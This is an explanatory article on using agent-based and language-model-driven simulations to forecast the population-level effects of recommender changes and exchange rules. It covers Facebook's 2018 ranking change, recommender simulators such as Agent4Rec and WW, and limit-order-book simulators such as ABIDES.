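# Agent-Based Simulation as a Forecast of Population-Level Effects Before Deployment

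## What a simulation must predict about a deployed system

An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which many individually modelled participants act and interact, and their behaviour produces the patterns of the whole population. Social scientists have used such models since the 1970s to study segregation, the spread of innovations and financial instability. Builders of online platforms and markets can use them to test a new recommender, trading rule or platform feature on a simulated population before it goes live. They look for population-level effects, which are changes in an aggregate outcome that arise because many participants respond to the system and to each other. The simulated participants may be viewers choosing among videos, traders placing orders on an exchange or, in the newest kind of simulator, social-media users whose posts come from a large language model.

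### Facebook's ranking change of 2018

In January 2018 Facebook changed how it ranked the News Feed, the personalised scroll of posts where its users spend most of their time. Adam Mosseri, the head of News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that posts likely to start conversations between friends would move up and that publishers and businesses would lose reach. According to internal documents reported in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), staff scored the result by giving one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and thirty for a significant comment, message or reshare.

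By the measures that Facebook watched, the change worked. Mark Zuckerberg had predicted that people would spend less time on the site, and they did. Tests that the company ran in August 2018 showed a slower fall in comments and, mostly, more people using Facebook each day. (Those tests came seven months after the launch; Hagey and Horwitz mention none from before it.)

Over the same months, publishers and political parties changed what they posted. The chief executive of BuzzFeed complained to Facebook that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". One Polish party's social-media team told Facebook's researchers that the new ranking had led it to shift from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative. When Facebook surveyed its users that summer, many said their feeds had got worse.

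How much the posters changed their behavior is less certain. BuzzFeed had lost traffic and had an interest in complaining, and the 80% is one unnamed party's estimate of its own conduct. An outside analyst examined the official pages of Poland's two largest parties for The Washington Post (2021). He found that one had turned negative in 2015, well before the change, while the other grew more positive after 2018. But his data also showed that negative posts became more likely to get many shares after 2018. So there is decent evidence that the reward for negative posts rose, but only weak evidence on how many more negative posts the parties made.

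Facebook wanted closer ties between users and greater well-being, but its system optimised interaction points, a measurable substitute known as a proxy objective. The parties' media teams were strategic participants, meaning that they chose their actions based on the rules and on what they expected others to do. Facebook had foreseen one strategy, "engagement bait", or posts that goad people into commenting, and Mosseri promised to keep demoting such posts. But an attack on a political opponent draws comments without any goading, and Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks brought the highest engagement.

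### Why logs and small experiments fall short

The easiest way to judge a new recommender is to replay old data. An engineer hides part of each user's recorded history, has the new system make recommendations based on the rest, and counts how many of the hidden items it picks. But users could react only to what the old system showed them. *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026) points out that the new system therefore gets no credit for recommending something a user would have liked but never saw.

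Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026), in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, measured how much this matters. They ranked 97 configurations of recommendation models on logs from the film-rating site MovieLens, then ranked them again on much denser data, in which 51 users had judged a large pool of recommended films. The best agreement between the two rankings, by Kendall's tau (1 for identical order, 0 for no relation), was 0.43, so about seven pairs of models in ten stood in the same order. For the target they considered most practical, a short list of films that users very much wanted to see, the best value was 0.29. Two models that did very well with the 51 users came only 40th and 38th in the log-based ranking that agreed best overall. Fifty-one people is a small panel, and the researchers found that the agreement depends on the dataset.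 Denser logs would not solve the Facebook problem, because no log from 2017 contains the posts that parties wrote in response to the rules of 2018.

An A/B test, a live experiment that randomly assigns users to two versions of a system, captures reactions to the new version. Its standard analysis assumes that the version one person gets does not affect anyone else's outcome. This assumption often fails on platforms, a problem called interference. Suppose a platform gives extra distribution to a random half of its creators. Their videos displace some of the other half's videos in the same viewers' feeds, so the comparison group does worse than it would have without the experiment, and the boost looks more effective than it would be if every creator had it. Platforms can separate the two groups, including their viewers, but *The Price of Isolation* (2026) shows that the smaller catalogue on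 each side then introduces a different distortion.

A small test can also miss how posters would respond to a new ranking. If 1% of readers see it, a political party still gets nearly all its reach under the old one and has no reason to write differently. In *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022) argue that A/B tests miss creators' responses because a platform cannot easily sort creators into separate treatment groups and because creators take time to adapt after a release. In *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, Zheng and Zhao (2025), two engineers at the games platform Roblox, report that their company tested a new thumbnail format in two phases and found no significant effect in either, but analyses after each launch showed a gain. They suggest one likely cause is that creators redrew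 their thumbnails once the format was live. They publish no figures, and analyses made after launch lack the original test's randomised comparison group, so other things may have contributed to the gain.

Tests can also end too early to show lasting effects. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that tried to get people to bed by boosting clips of celebrities urging sleep between 1 and 5 a.m. In a randomised experiment, the treated users' late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign week, and their use stayed higher for weeks after the boost stopped. The researchers' explanation is that viewers liked the celebrities. Later updates to the recommender drew on those viewers' responses and gave related videos more weight. An experiment that ended with the campaign would have missed the lasting increase.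 Because the recommender itself adapted, a simulation has to include its learning procedure and cannot use a frozen copy of today's model.

### The forecasting problem

Let $m$ stand for the rules of a system, including any procedure by which it learns. Let $b(m)$ be the way participants behave once they have adjusted to those rules, and let $Y(m, b)$ be the aggregate outcome of interest. If the builders replace $m$ with $m'$, the full effect is

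$$\Delta = Y(m', b(m')) - Y(m, b(m)).$$

Adding and subtracting $Y(m', b(m))$, the outcome under new rules and old behaviour, splits this into two parts:

$$\Delta = \underbrace{Y(m', b(m)) - Y(m, b(m))}_{\text{mechanical effect}} + \underbrace{Y(m', b(m')) - Y(m', b(m))}_{\text{behavioural response}}.$$

The mechanical effect of a rule change is the effect it would have if every participant kept behaving as before. The behavioural response is the further effect of participants changing what they do. (These definitions assume that the rules change first and behaviour second; the reverse order would divide the same total differently.) The mechanical effect of Facebook's change was probably large. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) compares the feeds that users saw with a statistical projection of what they would have seen without the change, and finds that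 the share of political posts shifted immediately and stayed shifted. Reordering existing posts would shift the share immediately, while a behavioural response would take longer because parties need time to learn what works.

In this notation, a small A/B test estimates roughly the mechanical effect plus any change in the treated users' own behavior. Zheng and Zhao define the error of such a test as its estimate minus the effect of a full launch. They expect this error to be usually negative, because creators have not yet adapted to the new version and so it looks worse than it is. That is plausible when $Y$ is something creators benefit from raising, such as clicks. If $Y$ is the reader's satisfaction, creators may adapt in ways that lower it, and the small test would then make the new version look better than it is.

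A proxy and the true objective can therefore agree on the mechanical effect but disagree on the behavioural response. For example, in an invented feed of 100 posts, a passive video earns 10 interaction points and is worth 1 to the reader, a friend's post earns 60 and is worth 3, and a political attack earns 100 and is worth −2.

| | Videos | Friends' posts | Attacks | Proxy (points) | Value to reader |
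|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules, old behaviour | 60 | 30 | 10 | 3,400 | 130 |
| New rules, old behaviour | 40 | 45 | 15 | 4,600 | 145 |
| New rules, new behaviour | 30 | 25 | 45 | 6,300 | 15 |

The mechanical effect adds 1,200 points and raises value by 15. Once posters learn what the ranking rewards, their response adds another 1,700 points but lowers value by 130. Someone who tracked only points would see continued improvement and miss the drop in value.

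Hron and colleagues found a related reversal in a formal model they call an exposure game. Each creator chooses what to make to win as much of users' attention as possible, given what the others make. A parameter sets the level of exploration, meaning how evenly the algorithm spreads attention beyond the top-scoring items. With a fixed catalogue, more exploration shows users a wider range of items. But when creators respond to the algorithm, strong exploration encourages them to make broadly appealing content, while weak exploration leads them to specialise. Hron and colleagues also prove that the game may have no stable outcome in which every creator settles on one item. For some rules, then, $b(m')$ may keep changing, so a forecast must include the date to which it applies.

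For small changes there is a way to calculate the response without simulating anyone. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) works it out for online advertising, where a publisher ranks ads partly by a scoring parameter $\theta$ and advertisers choose bids $b_a$:

$$\frac{dY}{d\theta} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial Y}{\partial \theta}}_{\text{mechanical}} + \underbrace{\sum_a \frac{db_a}{d\theta} \cdot \frac{\partial Y}{\partial b_a}}_{\text{behavioural}}.$$

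The term $\partial Y/\partial\theta$ is the mechanical effect of a slight change in scoring. The factor $db_a/d\theta$ is how much advertiser $a$ changes its bid per unit of change in $\theta$, so the sum is the behavioural response. The method finds this factor by assuming that each advertiser's current bid is already its best one and calculating how that best bid shifts with $\theta$. The formula covers only advertisers active enough for the publisher to estimate what a click is worth to them, and it leaves out those who might start bidding under the new rules. It also holds only for very small changes, and Facebook's overhaul was larger than that.

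### Where the method comes from

For larger steps, an agent-based model builds $b(m')$ up from assumptions about individuals. The usual starting point is Thomas Schelling's 1971 segregation model, which placed two groups on a board and let each person move when too few neighbours belonged to their own group. Sharply divided neighbourhoods formed even though everyone would have been content in a mixed one. Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell's *Growing Artificial Societies* (1996) modelled a simple economy whose inhabitants gather and trade sugar and spice. In the same decade, W. Brian Arthur, John Holland and colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute built an artificial stock market. Its traders kept the forecasting rules that had predicted prices well and replaced the others, and bubbles and crashes appeared when they revised their rules quickly. *Validation is the central challenge for generative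 social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) describes how the method stalled after 2010, as critics objected that modellers were inventing behavioural rules with little link to data, and how language models have revived it. The paper also notes that when any of these models reproduces a pattern, it shows one mechanism that could cause the pattern, and others might do so equally well. Schelling's model, for instance, leaves out red-lining, which could also produce segregation. This is a serious problem for forecasting because two mechanisms that produce the same pattern today can respond quite differently to a new rule.

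### Exploring, ranking and predicting

How much of this a builder must get right depends on the use. The least demanding use is exploring what could happen. *WES* (Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues, 2020) describes a Facebook simulator called WW, in which bots act on the platform's real code but are isolated from real users. Engineers can alter the layer between the bots and the platform to imitate a change, such as a proposed privacy restriction, and watch what the bots do. Some bots play scammers and earn a reward for finding suitable victims. The paper distinguishes "platform realism", which WW has because it runs the real code, from "end user realism", which it may lack, and notes that nobody knows what realistic behaviour would be for a brand-new feature. A lack of end user realism is often acceptable for exploration, because a loophole that a bot finds in the real code exists whether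 or not the bot resembles a human scammer. However, finding the loophole doesn't show how many people would use it.

Ranking two candidate rules, $m_1$ and $m_2$, requires more, because the builder needs to know which of $Y(m_1, b(m_1))$ and $Y(m_2, b(m_2))$ is larger. A crude simulator can still rank them correctly if its errors affect both equally and cancel out, but errors about adaptation tend not to cancel, because different rules lead to different responses. In the invented feed above, a simulator whose posters never change would score the new ranking higher on reader value, by 145 to 130, but the correct comparison is 15 to 130 because posters adapt.

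Predicting the size of an effect is the hardest use of a simulator, because it must get both parts of the effect right in real units, and that depends on fitting its parameters to data. In the late 1990s a team modelled the Nasdaq stock market to see what would happen if prices could move in smaller steps. Outkin, in *An Agent-based Model of the Nasdaq Stock Market*, recalls that the aim was mainly qualitative, but the team did publish a forecast that trading volume would rise by between 15% and 600%. An exchange could plan for higher volume from that forecast, but could hardly use it to decide how much order-handling capacity to buy.

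## How recommender simulators work

A recommender simulator replaces users with code and runs the same loop as a live platform. Recommendations influence what the simulated users choose, the recommender retrains on those choices, and it then makes different recommendations. Population-level effects, such as a few items getting most of the attention, build up over many rounds of this loop. The simulator's forecast therefore depends on how its builders model each step.

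### One turn of the loop

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, built a simulator from the Amazon purchases of 1,021 people and the Last.fm listening records of 366. One turn of its loop goes like this:

1. User state. Each simulated user starts with the purchase or listening history of a real person.
2. Candidate items. The program collects items that the user might pick without a recommendation. It takes 40% from the items most popular with everyone, 40% from the user's own past favourites, and 20% at random from items new to the user.
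3. Ranking. The recommender gives every item a score for this user and puts the highest-scoring ones on a list.
4. Choice. With a probability called the adoption rate, the user picks something from the recommender's list. Otherwise the user picks from the candidates.
5. Logging. The program adds the choice to its record of who consumed what.
6. State update. The choice changes the user's favourites and the item's popularity, and later choices depend on both.
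7. Retraining. After each block of simulated days, the recommender trains again on the record, which by now mixes real choices with simulated ones.

A common rule for the choice step is the multinomial logit, which Barlacchi and colleagues use for picks made without a recommendation:

$$P(i \mid u,t) = \frac{e^{V_{ui}(t)/\tau}}{\sum_{j \in C_{ut}} e^{V_{uj}(t)/\tau}}$$

Here $C_{ut}$ is the set of candidates, $V_{ui}$ is the utility of item $i$ to user $u$ (how attractive the item is to that user), and $\tau$ sets how random the choice is. If three items have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, a user picks the first one 67% of the time when $\tau = 1$ and 87% of the time when $\tau = 0.5$.

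The logit doesn't say where the utilities come from. Barlacchi and colleagues use

$$V_{ui} = c_u + G_u \log(1+s_i) + \frac{\lambda}{1+s_i} + \text{noise},$$

where $s_i$ is the item's popularity, $G_u$ measures how unevenly the user spreads their own purchases, and $\lambda$ gives rare items a boost. The first term, the user's average activity, is the same for every item, so it cancels out of the logit. Apart from the noise, an item's attraction then depends only on how popular it is. Personal taste enters mainly through the 40% of candidates that come from the user's own history.

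Some simulators also let tastes change. A simple rule moves a user's taste a small step towards whatever they have just consumed:

$$x_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,x_t + \alpha\, z_i$$

The vector $x_t$ holds the share of the user's taste that goes to each genre, $z_i$ holds the genres of the chosen item, and $\alpha$ is how fast the user's taste drifts. If a user whose taste is half comedy watches ten comedies in a row, comedy's share rises to 70% if $\alpha$ is 0.05, but only to 55% if it is 0.01.

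Modellers can use logs to identify the items' genres and to estimate each user's starting taste and how strongly choices respond to utility. (Only the ratio $V/\tau$ affects choices, so the modeller can fix $\tau$ at any convenient value and estimate the scale of $V$.) The drift speed $\alpha$ is much harder to estimate. A person who watches more comedy after a recommender starts promoting it may have come to like comedy more, or may just be seeing more of it, and modellers can't easily separate the two from a log. Barlacchi and colleagues use real data to train their recommenders and count popularity, but they assume the 40/40/20 mix of candidates and vary the adoption rate between runs.

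Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025), in *From Previous Plays to Long-Term Tastes*, did fit a parameter of this kind to data. Their rule comes from ACT-R, a theory of human memory, and scores a listener's current attraction to genre $g$ as

$$B(g,u) = \sum_j t_j^{-d},$$

where $t_j$ is the number of hours since the listener played item $j$ of that genre. With $d = 0.5$, a play from 100 hours ago counts a tenth as much as one from an hour ago. A higher $d$ makes recent plays matter more. The researchers tried six values of $d$ for each listener and kept the one whose simulated listening best matched the real person's.

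Under both rules, users drift without noticing. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher, 2025) models some users who do notice and use the platform less to limit how far it shifts their opinions.

### How a recommender gets stuck on a wrong estimate

Retraining matters because a recommender collects data mostly on the items it shows. Suppose it has shown each of two videos 50 times. Video A got 6 clicks and video B got 4, although viewers would click on either one 10% of the time. The recommender therefore estimates click rates of 12% for A and 8% for B.

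If the recommender always shows the video with the higher estimate, it keeps showing A. After 1,000 more showings at the true rate, A has 106 clicks in 1,050, so its estimate has fallen to 10.1%. That is close to the true rate but still above B's estimate, which remains at 8% because B hasn't been shown. The recommender can recover only if an unlucky run pulls A's estimate below B's. The chance of that ever happening is about 35%, so in about 65% of cases B is never shown again.

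The total number of clicks is the same either way, since viewers like the two videos equally. Someone tracking only total clicks would miss that B's maker had lost the whole audience. If the recommender instead gave B a tenth of those 1,000 showings, B would collect about 10 more clicks and its estimate would rise to 9.3%.

### Hand-written users and users learned from logs

In RecSim, a toolkit that Google researchers released in 2019, the modeller specifies by hand the users' interests, how they choose items and how their interests change. A recommender then learns by trial and error which recommendations work best over a long session. RecSim NG, released in 2021, lets modellers write these parts as probability models and fit the parameters to data. Because the modeller puts the effects into a hand-built environment, it can test whether a learning method copes with a known effect, but it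 can't show whether that effect occurs in real users.

KuaiSim (2023) learned its simulated users' reactions from the logs of Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (Bougie, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) reports that early simulators learned from yes-or-no feedback, while KuaiSim supported a richer set of interactions. A simulator trained on logs should predict routine reactions to familiar content well, but it has to extrapolate how people would react to items that the old recommender never showed them.

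### Users played by a language model

Simulators can also use a language model to guess how a user will respond to recommendations, because the model has been trained on a lot of text about films, books and the people who like them. In Agent4Rec (2024), a prompt summarises a real user's likes and dislikes and adds a few traits, such as how active the user is and how closely their ratings match other people's. The program shows recommendations one page at a time. The language model predicts which items the user would watch, and then whether they would go to the next page or leave.

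*SimUSER* (Bougie and Watanabe, 2025) gives its agents fuller personas, a memory, and the ability to see an item's thumbnail. Film-rating datasets rarely record a person's job or personality, so SimUSER has a language model propose several personas and keeps the one most consistent with the user's history. Such a persona may fit the ratings well and still describe someone quite unlike the actual user.

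Both of these simulators rely mostly on prompting. *AlignUSER* (Bougie, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the language model itself, in two stages. The model first learns to predict which page follows an action, for example that clicking a product opens its details. Then, for each recorded human action, the program uses the model to draw three other plausible actions and works out where each would have led. The model writes an explanation of why the human's choice was better, and it trains on the explanation together with the choice. Because the model is given the human's choice before it writes the explanation, the reason it produces may not be the person's actual reason.

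ContextSim, from the same team at Woven by Toyota, adds a daily schedule of activities and places for each agent. The program uses this schedule to derive a time of day, a mood, a budget and a purpose for opening the app. The same shopper might look for luggage before a trip and furniture after moving house.

To check that the agents know their own tastes, Bougie and colleagues gave each of 1,000 ContextSim agents 20 titles and asked which ones its human counterpart had interacted with. When half the films were ones the person had watched, the agents were right 82.4% of the time. When only one in ten was, they were right 71.2% of the time, and they found 38% of the watched films. ContextSim beat the earlier simulators on this test, but an agent that answered "no" to every film would have been right 90% of the time. That is a weakness for a simulator of recommendations, because in a real catalogue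 most items are ones the user will never touch. (The team has also compared its agents with past A/B tests, which is a more direct check.)

*RecoWorld* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly at Meta, proposes a simulator for recommenders that take instructions from users. A language model plays the user, and for each item it can click, comment, share, like, watch for some number of seconds, skip, or leave the session. Before leaving, the simulated user reviews what went wrong and may give the recommender an instruction, such as "show me more interesting content". The recommender then revises its list and the session continues. The recommender trains on session totals such as time spent, so it will learn whatever keeps the language model from choosing to leave. RecoWorld is a blueprint with no reported experiments, so it is not yet known whether the same things would keep a person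 from leaving.

### Bots on Facebook's real code

All of these designs use a simplified platform, whereas the bots in WW, Facebook's simulator, act on the real one. Ahlgren and colleagues explain that these bots are test accounts that bypass the user interface and call Facebook's internal software directly. A message from one bot to another passes through the same back-end code as a real user's message, within a codebase of several hundred million lines. Privacy rules and a control layer keep the bots away from real users. Read-only bots may look at parts of the real network, but bots that write need their own synthetic network.

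WW also differs from RecSim in that some of its simulated users learn, whereas in RecSim the recommender learns and the users follow a script. Facebook trains some of these learning bots to break its rules. The scammer bots try different actions and repeat whatever finds them victims. Facebook (2020) describes others that try to buy guns or drugs. Bots that try to reach another bot's private photos can reveal a privacy bug. Engineers can apply a different version of the platform's protections to each scammer bot, which lets them search automatically for a version that hinders scammers and barely affects ordinary users.

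A bot trained this way is closer to a strategic participant than any of the simulated viewers above, because it can retrain when new rules change what earns it a reward. But the victims follow fixed rules. Ahlgren and colleagues also list the arms race between protections and scammers, in which each keeps adapting to the other, as an open problem. A protection that stops today's bots may stop real scammers only until they find a way around it.

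Bots used to find bugs can be much cruder. Ahlgren and colleagues found that up to 25% of the most serious bugs on the live platform arose from interactions between users, which tests of a single user tend to miss. On Messenger, bots that only messaged each other regularly exposed some of these bugs, which showed up as a drop in the number of messages sent. Because the simulation runs on the platform's real code, bots that act much faster than people can cause errors that would never occur in normal use, so engineers can't always simulate months of activity in hours. In July 2020 Facebook described the project as at a "research-only stage".

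### Findings on popularity and diversity

Academic simulators need little enough computation to run for many rounds, and researchers have used them mostly to study whether recommenders narrow what each person consumes or make people's consumption more alike. For *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems* (2026), Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach ran eight personalised recommenders for 50 rounds on four datasets of films, music and consumer products. In each round, every user received a list of 30 items, picked one and rated it, and then the recommender retrained.

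Consumption almost always became concentrated on fewer items. On data from the review site Epinions, a recommender that chose at random would have raised the average item's popularity by about one rating per round. The items that the real algorithms recommended gained popularity markedly faster. The researchers also tested two ways of re-ranking the lists to favour less popular items. On the larger of the two MovieLens datasets, these reduced the bias for the whole run, but only at high strength. On the sparser Epinions data, they sometimes had little effect.

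The way users are simulated makes this concentration very likely. They pick at random from the list of 30 items, regardless of taste, and then give a rating drawn from a narrow range around 4 out of 5. They never find anything outside the list and hardly ever dislike what they pick, so their ratings keep reinforcing whatever the recommender already favoured. Differences between algorithms are more informative than the overall trend, because every algorithm was tested on the same simulated users. For instance, BPRMF heavily favoured popular items on both MovieLens and Epinions, while iALS, which was the most accurate in the long run, generally did not.

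Barlacchi and colleagues also let users choose outside the list, and their finding about individual variety depends on which results are compared. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) used an earlier version of the simulator with the purchases of 2,191 Amazon customers. They concluded that recommenders make each person's purchases more varied while concentrating total demand on a few popular items. In the 2026 version, they call the gain in individual variety "illusory". At any fixed adoption rate, individual variety falls over time with every recommender they tried and on both datasets. The gain appears only when they compare the final states of runs with different adoption rates.

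The comparison between runs, however, is the relevant one for deciding whether to deploy a recommender, because it compares higher and lower use of the recommender at the same date. Barlacchi and colleagues also report that the adoption rate mainly affects the level of variety and has little effect on how it changes over time, which suggests that the recommender isn't the main cause of the decline. A more likely cause is the assumption that 40% of a user's own candidates are past favourites. Their 2025 paper measures variety by how evenly a person's purchases are spread across the items they have bought, so every repeat purchase of a favourite lowers it. Similarly, the simulated users find popular items attractive even without a recommendation, so some concentration of demand would occur anyway.

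Neither team's simulator includes creators who change what they make in response to the ranking.

### Comparing simulated with real consumption

Since the choice rule has so much influence, *From Monolith to Mosaic* (Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera, 2025) tested which rules resemble how real people choose. The study took 2,461 MovieLens users, trained recommenders on data up to the end of 2008, and simulated the next 24 months under 14 common choice rules. One rule always takes the top two recommendations, another picks two at random, and others favour items near the top of the list to varying degrees. The study then compared the genres each simulated user watched with those the real person watched.

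No rule suited most users, and the best one, which strongly favours the top of the list, was the closest match for at most 25.8% of them. Giving each user the rule that suited them best raised the average match only slightly, for example from 0.873 to 0.878 out of 1 with one recommender. Even that gain may be overstated, because the researchers picked each user's rule using the same months on which they scored it.

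The scores are also less impressive than they look, because the simulated and real profiles both include the person's actual viewing from before the simulation began. This overlap raises every score. Even with recommendations chosen at random, the best rule scored 0.864. A stricter measure is the share of months in which a simulated user picked at least one film that the real person rated that month, and the best result was about 4%. That is understandable with nearly 14,000 films to choose from, but it means these simulators cannot predict which films a particular person will watch.

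Their study of music listeners avoided the shared-history problem and ran for longer. It followed 1,262 people aged 12 to 25 at the start. The researchers fitted the memory rule described above to six months of listening, then simulated the next four years. The match between simulated and real listening declined at every age, and fastest in the first two years. Among those who were 13 at the start, the match fell from 0.684 in the first month to 0.578 after a year and 0.497 by age 17. In the simulation, they chose about as much alternative music at 17 as at 13 (21.1% of new artists at 13 and 21.6% at 17), while the real teenagers' share fell from 17.1% to 12.9%. The exact figures for this group are uncertain because it had only 42 people.

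In the study, people's later listening had an average similarity of 0.632 to their own listening in the six months before the simulation started. The better of the two simulations reached 0.625 during the months on which the researchers fitted it, and did worse afterwards. A forecast that nobody's taste would change would therefore have done at least as well, partly because six months of listening gives a steadier picture of someone's taste than four simulated weeks. The simulated listeners could also choose only from ten recommended artists at a time, while real listeners hear about music from friends and elsewhere. Ungruh and colleagues recommend adding such outside discoveries, as Barlacchi and colleagues do with their candidate sets.

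### When an activity setting changes a user's taste

In language-model users, unlike hand-written ones, a trait can affect behaviour it shouldn't, because all of a persona's traits go into the same prompt. In Agent4Rec and SimUSER, the activity trait should affect only how long someone browses. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this by relabelling low-activity simulated users as highly active, with the description of their tastes unchanged. Each user saw 20 items on five pages, with the best matches first. Half the items were good matches in one condition, and one in ten in another. The table gives the average satisfaction scores on MovieLens.

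| | Half the items match | One in ten matches |
|---|---|---|
| Agent4Rec, low activity | 3.18 | 3.06 |
| Agent4Rec, high activity | 7.44 | 6.51 |
| SimUSER, low activity | 4.85 | 3.89 |
| SimUSER, high activity | 7.12 | 6.03 |

In Agent4Rec, the new label more than doubled satisfaction, while much worse recommendations lowered it by less than one point. Highly active simulated users kept browsing into the bad pages and accepted items further from their stated tastes. Real users seem to behave differently. In the MovieLens data, more active people give lower ratings on average (a Kendall's tau of −0.366), and in a dataset of Amazon CD purchases the correlation is also negative but very weak.

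The better list still gets the higher score in every row of the table. A builder who tested two recommenders on the same simulated people would have ranked these lists correctly, even though the scores are a poor measure of how satisfied anyone would be. But the ranking could be wrong if one of the recommenders also got people to browse more, because the simulator would count the extra browsing as satisfaction. A builder might have hoped to catch this confusion between engagement and value before launch.

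To correct this, Kim and colleagues compare each page with the user's past consumption and tell the language model whether it is above, near or below that person's usual standard. After two poor pages in a row, the simulated user must leave, whatever their activity level. These changes reduced the excess browsing and the inflated scores. However, a dissatisfied user now gives up when the researchers' rule requires it, so a forecast of how long people will tolerate a worse feed would depend on that rule.

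## How exchange simulators work

A stock exchange has written rules for who trades with whom and at what price, so a simulator can copy that part of the market exactly. Its builders still have to guess which orders traders will send, and traders may send different orders when the rules change. Recommender simulators have no part that can be copied exactly, since their builders have to guess even how a user chooses a film from a list.

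### The limit order book

Most exchanges keep a limit order book for each share. The book lists unfilled buy and sell orders, ranked by price and then by time of arrival. A limit order sets the worst price the trader will accept, and it stays in the book if nobody will trade at that price. A market order trades immediately at the best prices available.

Suppose the highest bid for a share is 99.98, and sellers offer 100 shares at 100.00 and 300 at 100.02. A trader sends a market order to buy 250. The exchange starts with the cheapest offer, so the trader gets 100 shares at 100.00 and 150 at 100.02, an average of 100.012 per share. This leaves 150 shares on offer at 100.02, and the spread, the gap between the best bid and the best offer, has widened from 0.02 to 0.04. Traders call the price movement that an order causes its market impact, and this first part of it follows from the rules alone.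 If the trader had instead sent a limit order at 100.00, it would have bought 100 shares, and the order for the other 150 would have joined the book as the new highest bid.

What happens next depends on how people react. Some sellers might add new offers at 100.00, while others might take the purchase as a sign of good news and raise their prices. The effects of a rule change also depend on both how the exchange processes orders and how people react. If the exchange let prices move in steps of 0.01 rather than 0.02, much like the change that the Nasdaq team modelled, a simulator could easily process an offer at 100.01, but its builders would have to decide who would make one.

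### The event queue in ABIDES

Byrd, Hybinette and Balch (2019), in *ABIDES*, present an open-source simulator that runs tens of thousands of trading agents on such a book. It keeps time in nanoseconds, as the Nasdaq exchange does, because a trader who arrives slightly earlier may get a better price. A central program, the kernel, holds a queue of future events and repeats these steps:

1. The kernel takes the earliest event from the queue and moves the clock to that event's time. The event is either a message for an agent or a wake-up call that the agent asked for.
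2. If the agent is still busy with an earlier task, the kernel puts the event back in the queue for the moment when the agent will be free.
3. Otherwise the agent receives the event and acts, perhaps by sending an order.
4. The kernel adds the agent's thinking time to that agent's own clock.
5. The kernel schedules the arrival of any message the agent has sent, after the thinking time, the network delay between the two parties and a small random delay.

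Suppose two traders wake at ten o'clock, and each wants to buy 100 shares from the book above. Each takes 50 microseconds to compute its order. One has a computer next to the exchange and a network delay of 20 microseconds, so its order arrives 70 microseconds after ten and gets the shares at 100.00. The other has a network delay of 100 microseconds, so its order arrives 150 microseconds after ten, and it pays 100.02. A builder can therefore test how much a faster connection is worth, or how much a sophisticated forecasting program loses by being slow. In the version published in 2020, Byrd and colleagues let the simulator measure how long each agent's program takes to run and use that time as the agent's computation delay.

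The exchange is also an agent, with no special powers over the kernel. Other agents can request its opening hours, the last traded price or the best bids and offers, and can send it limit orders and cancellations. A market order is a limit order with an extreme price. Agents can communicate only through these messages, which follow Nasdaq's message format.

American shares trade in many places at once. For *Adaptive Agents and Data Quality in Agent-Based Financial Markets*, Van Oort, Ratliff-Crain and colleagues (2022) built a simulator with 16 exchanges spread over four data centres in New Jersey, where a message takes about 100 microseconds on average to travel between sites. Traders at different sites can therefore see different prices at the same moment, which cannot happen with a single exchange.

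### What random traders can do

Some features of a market depend little on its traders and appear even when they choose prices at random. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, demonstrated this in an experiment that has shaped exchange simulation since. Sunder (2022), in *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, recalls that the experiment began in a course on program trading he taught after the crash of 1987. His students wrote trading programs and asked him to enter one too. He and Dhananjay Gode wrote a single line of code that picked a random price, and a market of twelve copies settled close to the price economic theory predicts. They suspected a bug and spent months looking for it.

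The 1993 experiment compared three kinds of trader in five markets with different patterns of supply and demand. Ladley (2012) describes the design in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*. Twelve traders were divided into buyers and sellers of an unnamed good. Each buyer had a private value for each unit, and each seller had a private cost. A buyer who valued a unit at 120 and bought it for 90 earned 30. Anyone could call out a price for one unit, and when a bid met an offer, the two traded at whichever price had come first. Each trade cancelled every other bid and offer. The human traders were graduate business students, who had four minutes per session, while the programs had 30 seconds.

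One kind of program, the unconstrained trader, picked any whole number from 1 to 200. The other, the constrained trader, picked at random too but never named a price at which it would lose money. Neither kind remembered or learned anything. Gode and Sunder measured allocative efficiency, the gains that all traders made together as a percentage of the most they could have made. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) reproduces their averages:

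| | Random, unconstrained | Random, no losses allowed | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market 1 | 90.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| Market 2 | 90.0 | 99.2 | 99.1 |
| Market 3 | 76.7 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| Market 4 | 48.8 | 98.2 | 99.1 |
| Market 5 | 86.0 | 97.1 | 90.2 |

The constrained programs came within about a point of the students in four markets and beat them by seven points in the fifth. Prices also moved towards the predicted level within each session, but fluctuated more than in the human markets.

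This happens because the buyers who value the good most and the sellers with the lowest costs tend to trade with each other early, as efficiency requires. A buyer who values the good at 150 bids anywhere from 0 to 150, and so meets an offer of 85 about 43% of the time, while a buyer who values it at 90 does so less than 6% of the time. Once the early traders have left, the rest have a narrower range of prices at which they can trade, and that range closes in on the predicted price.

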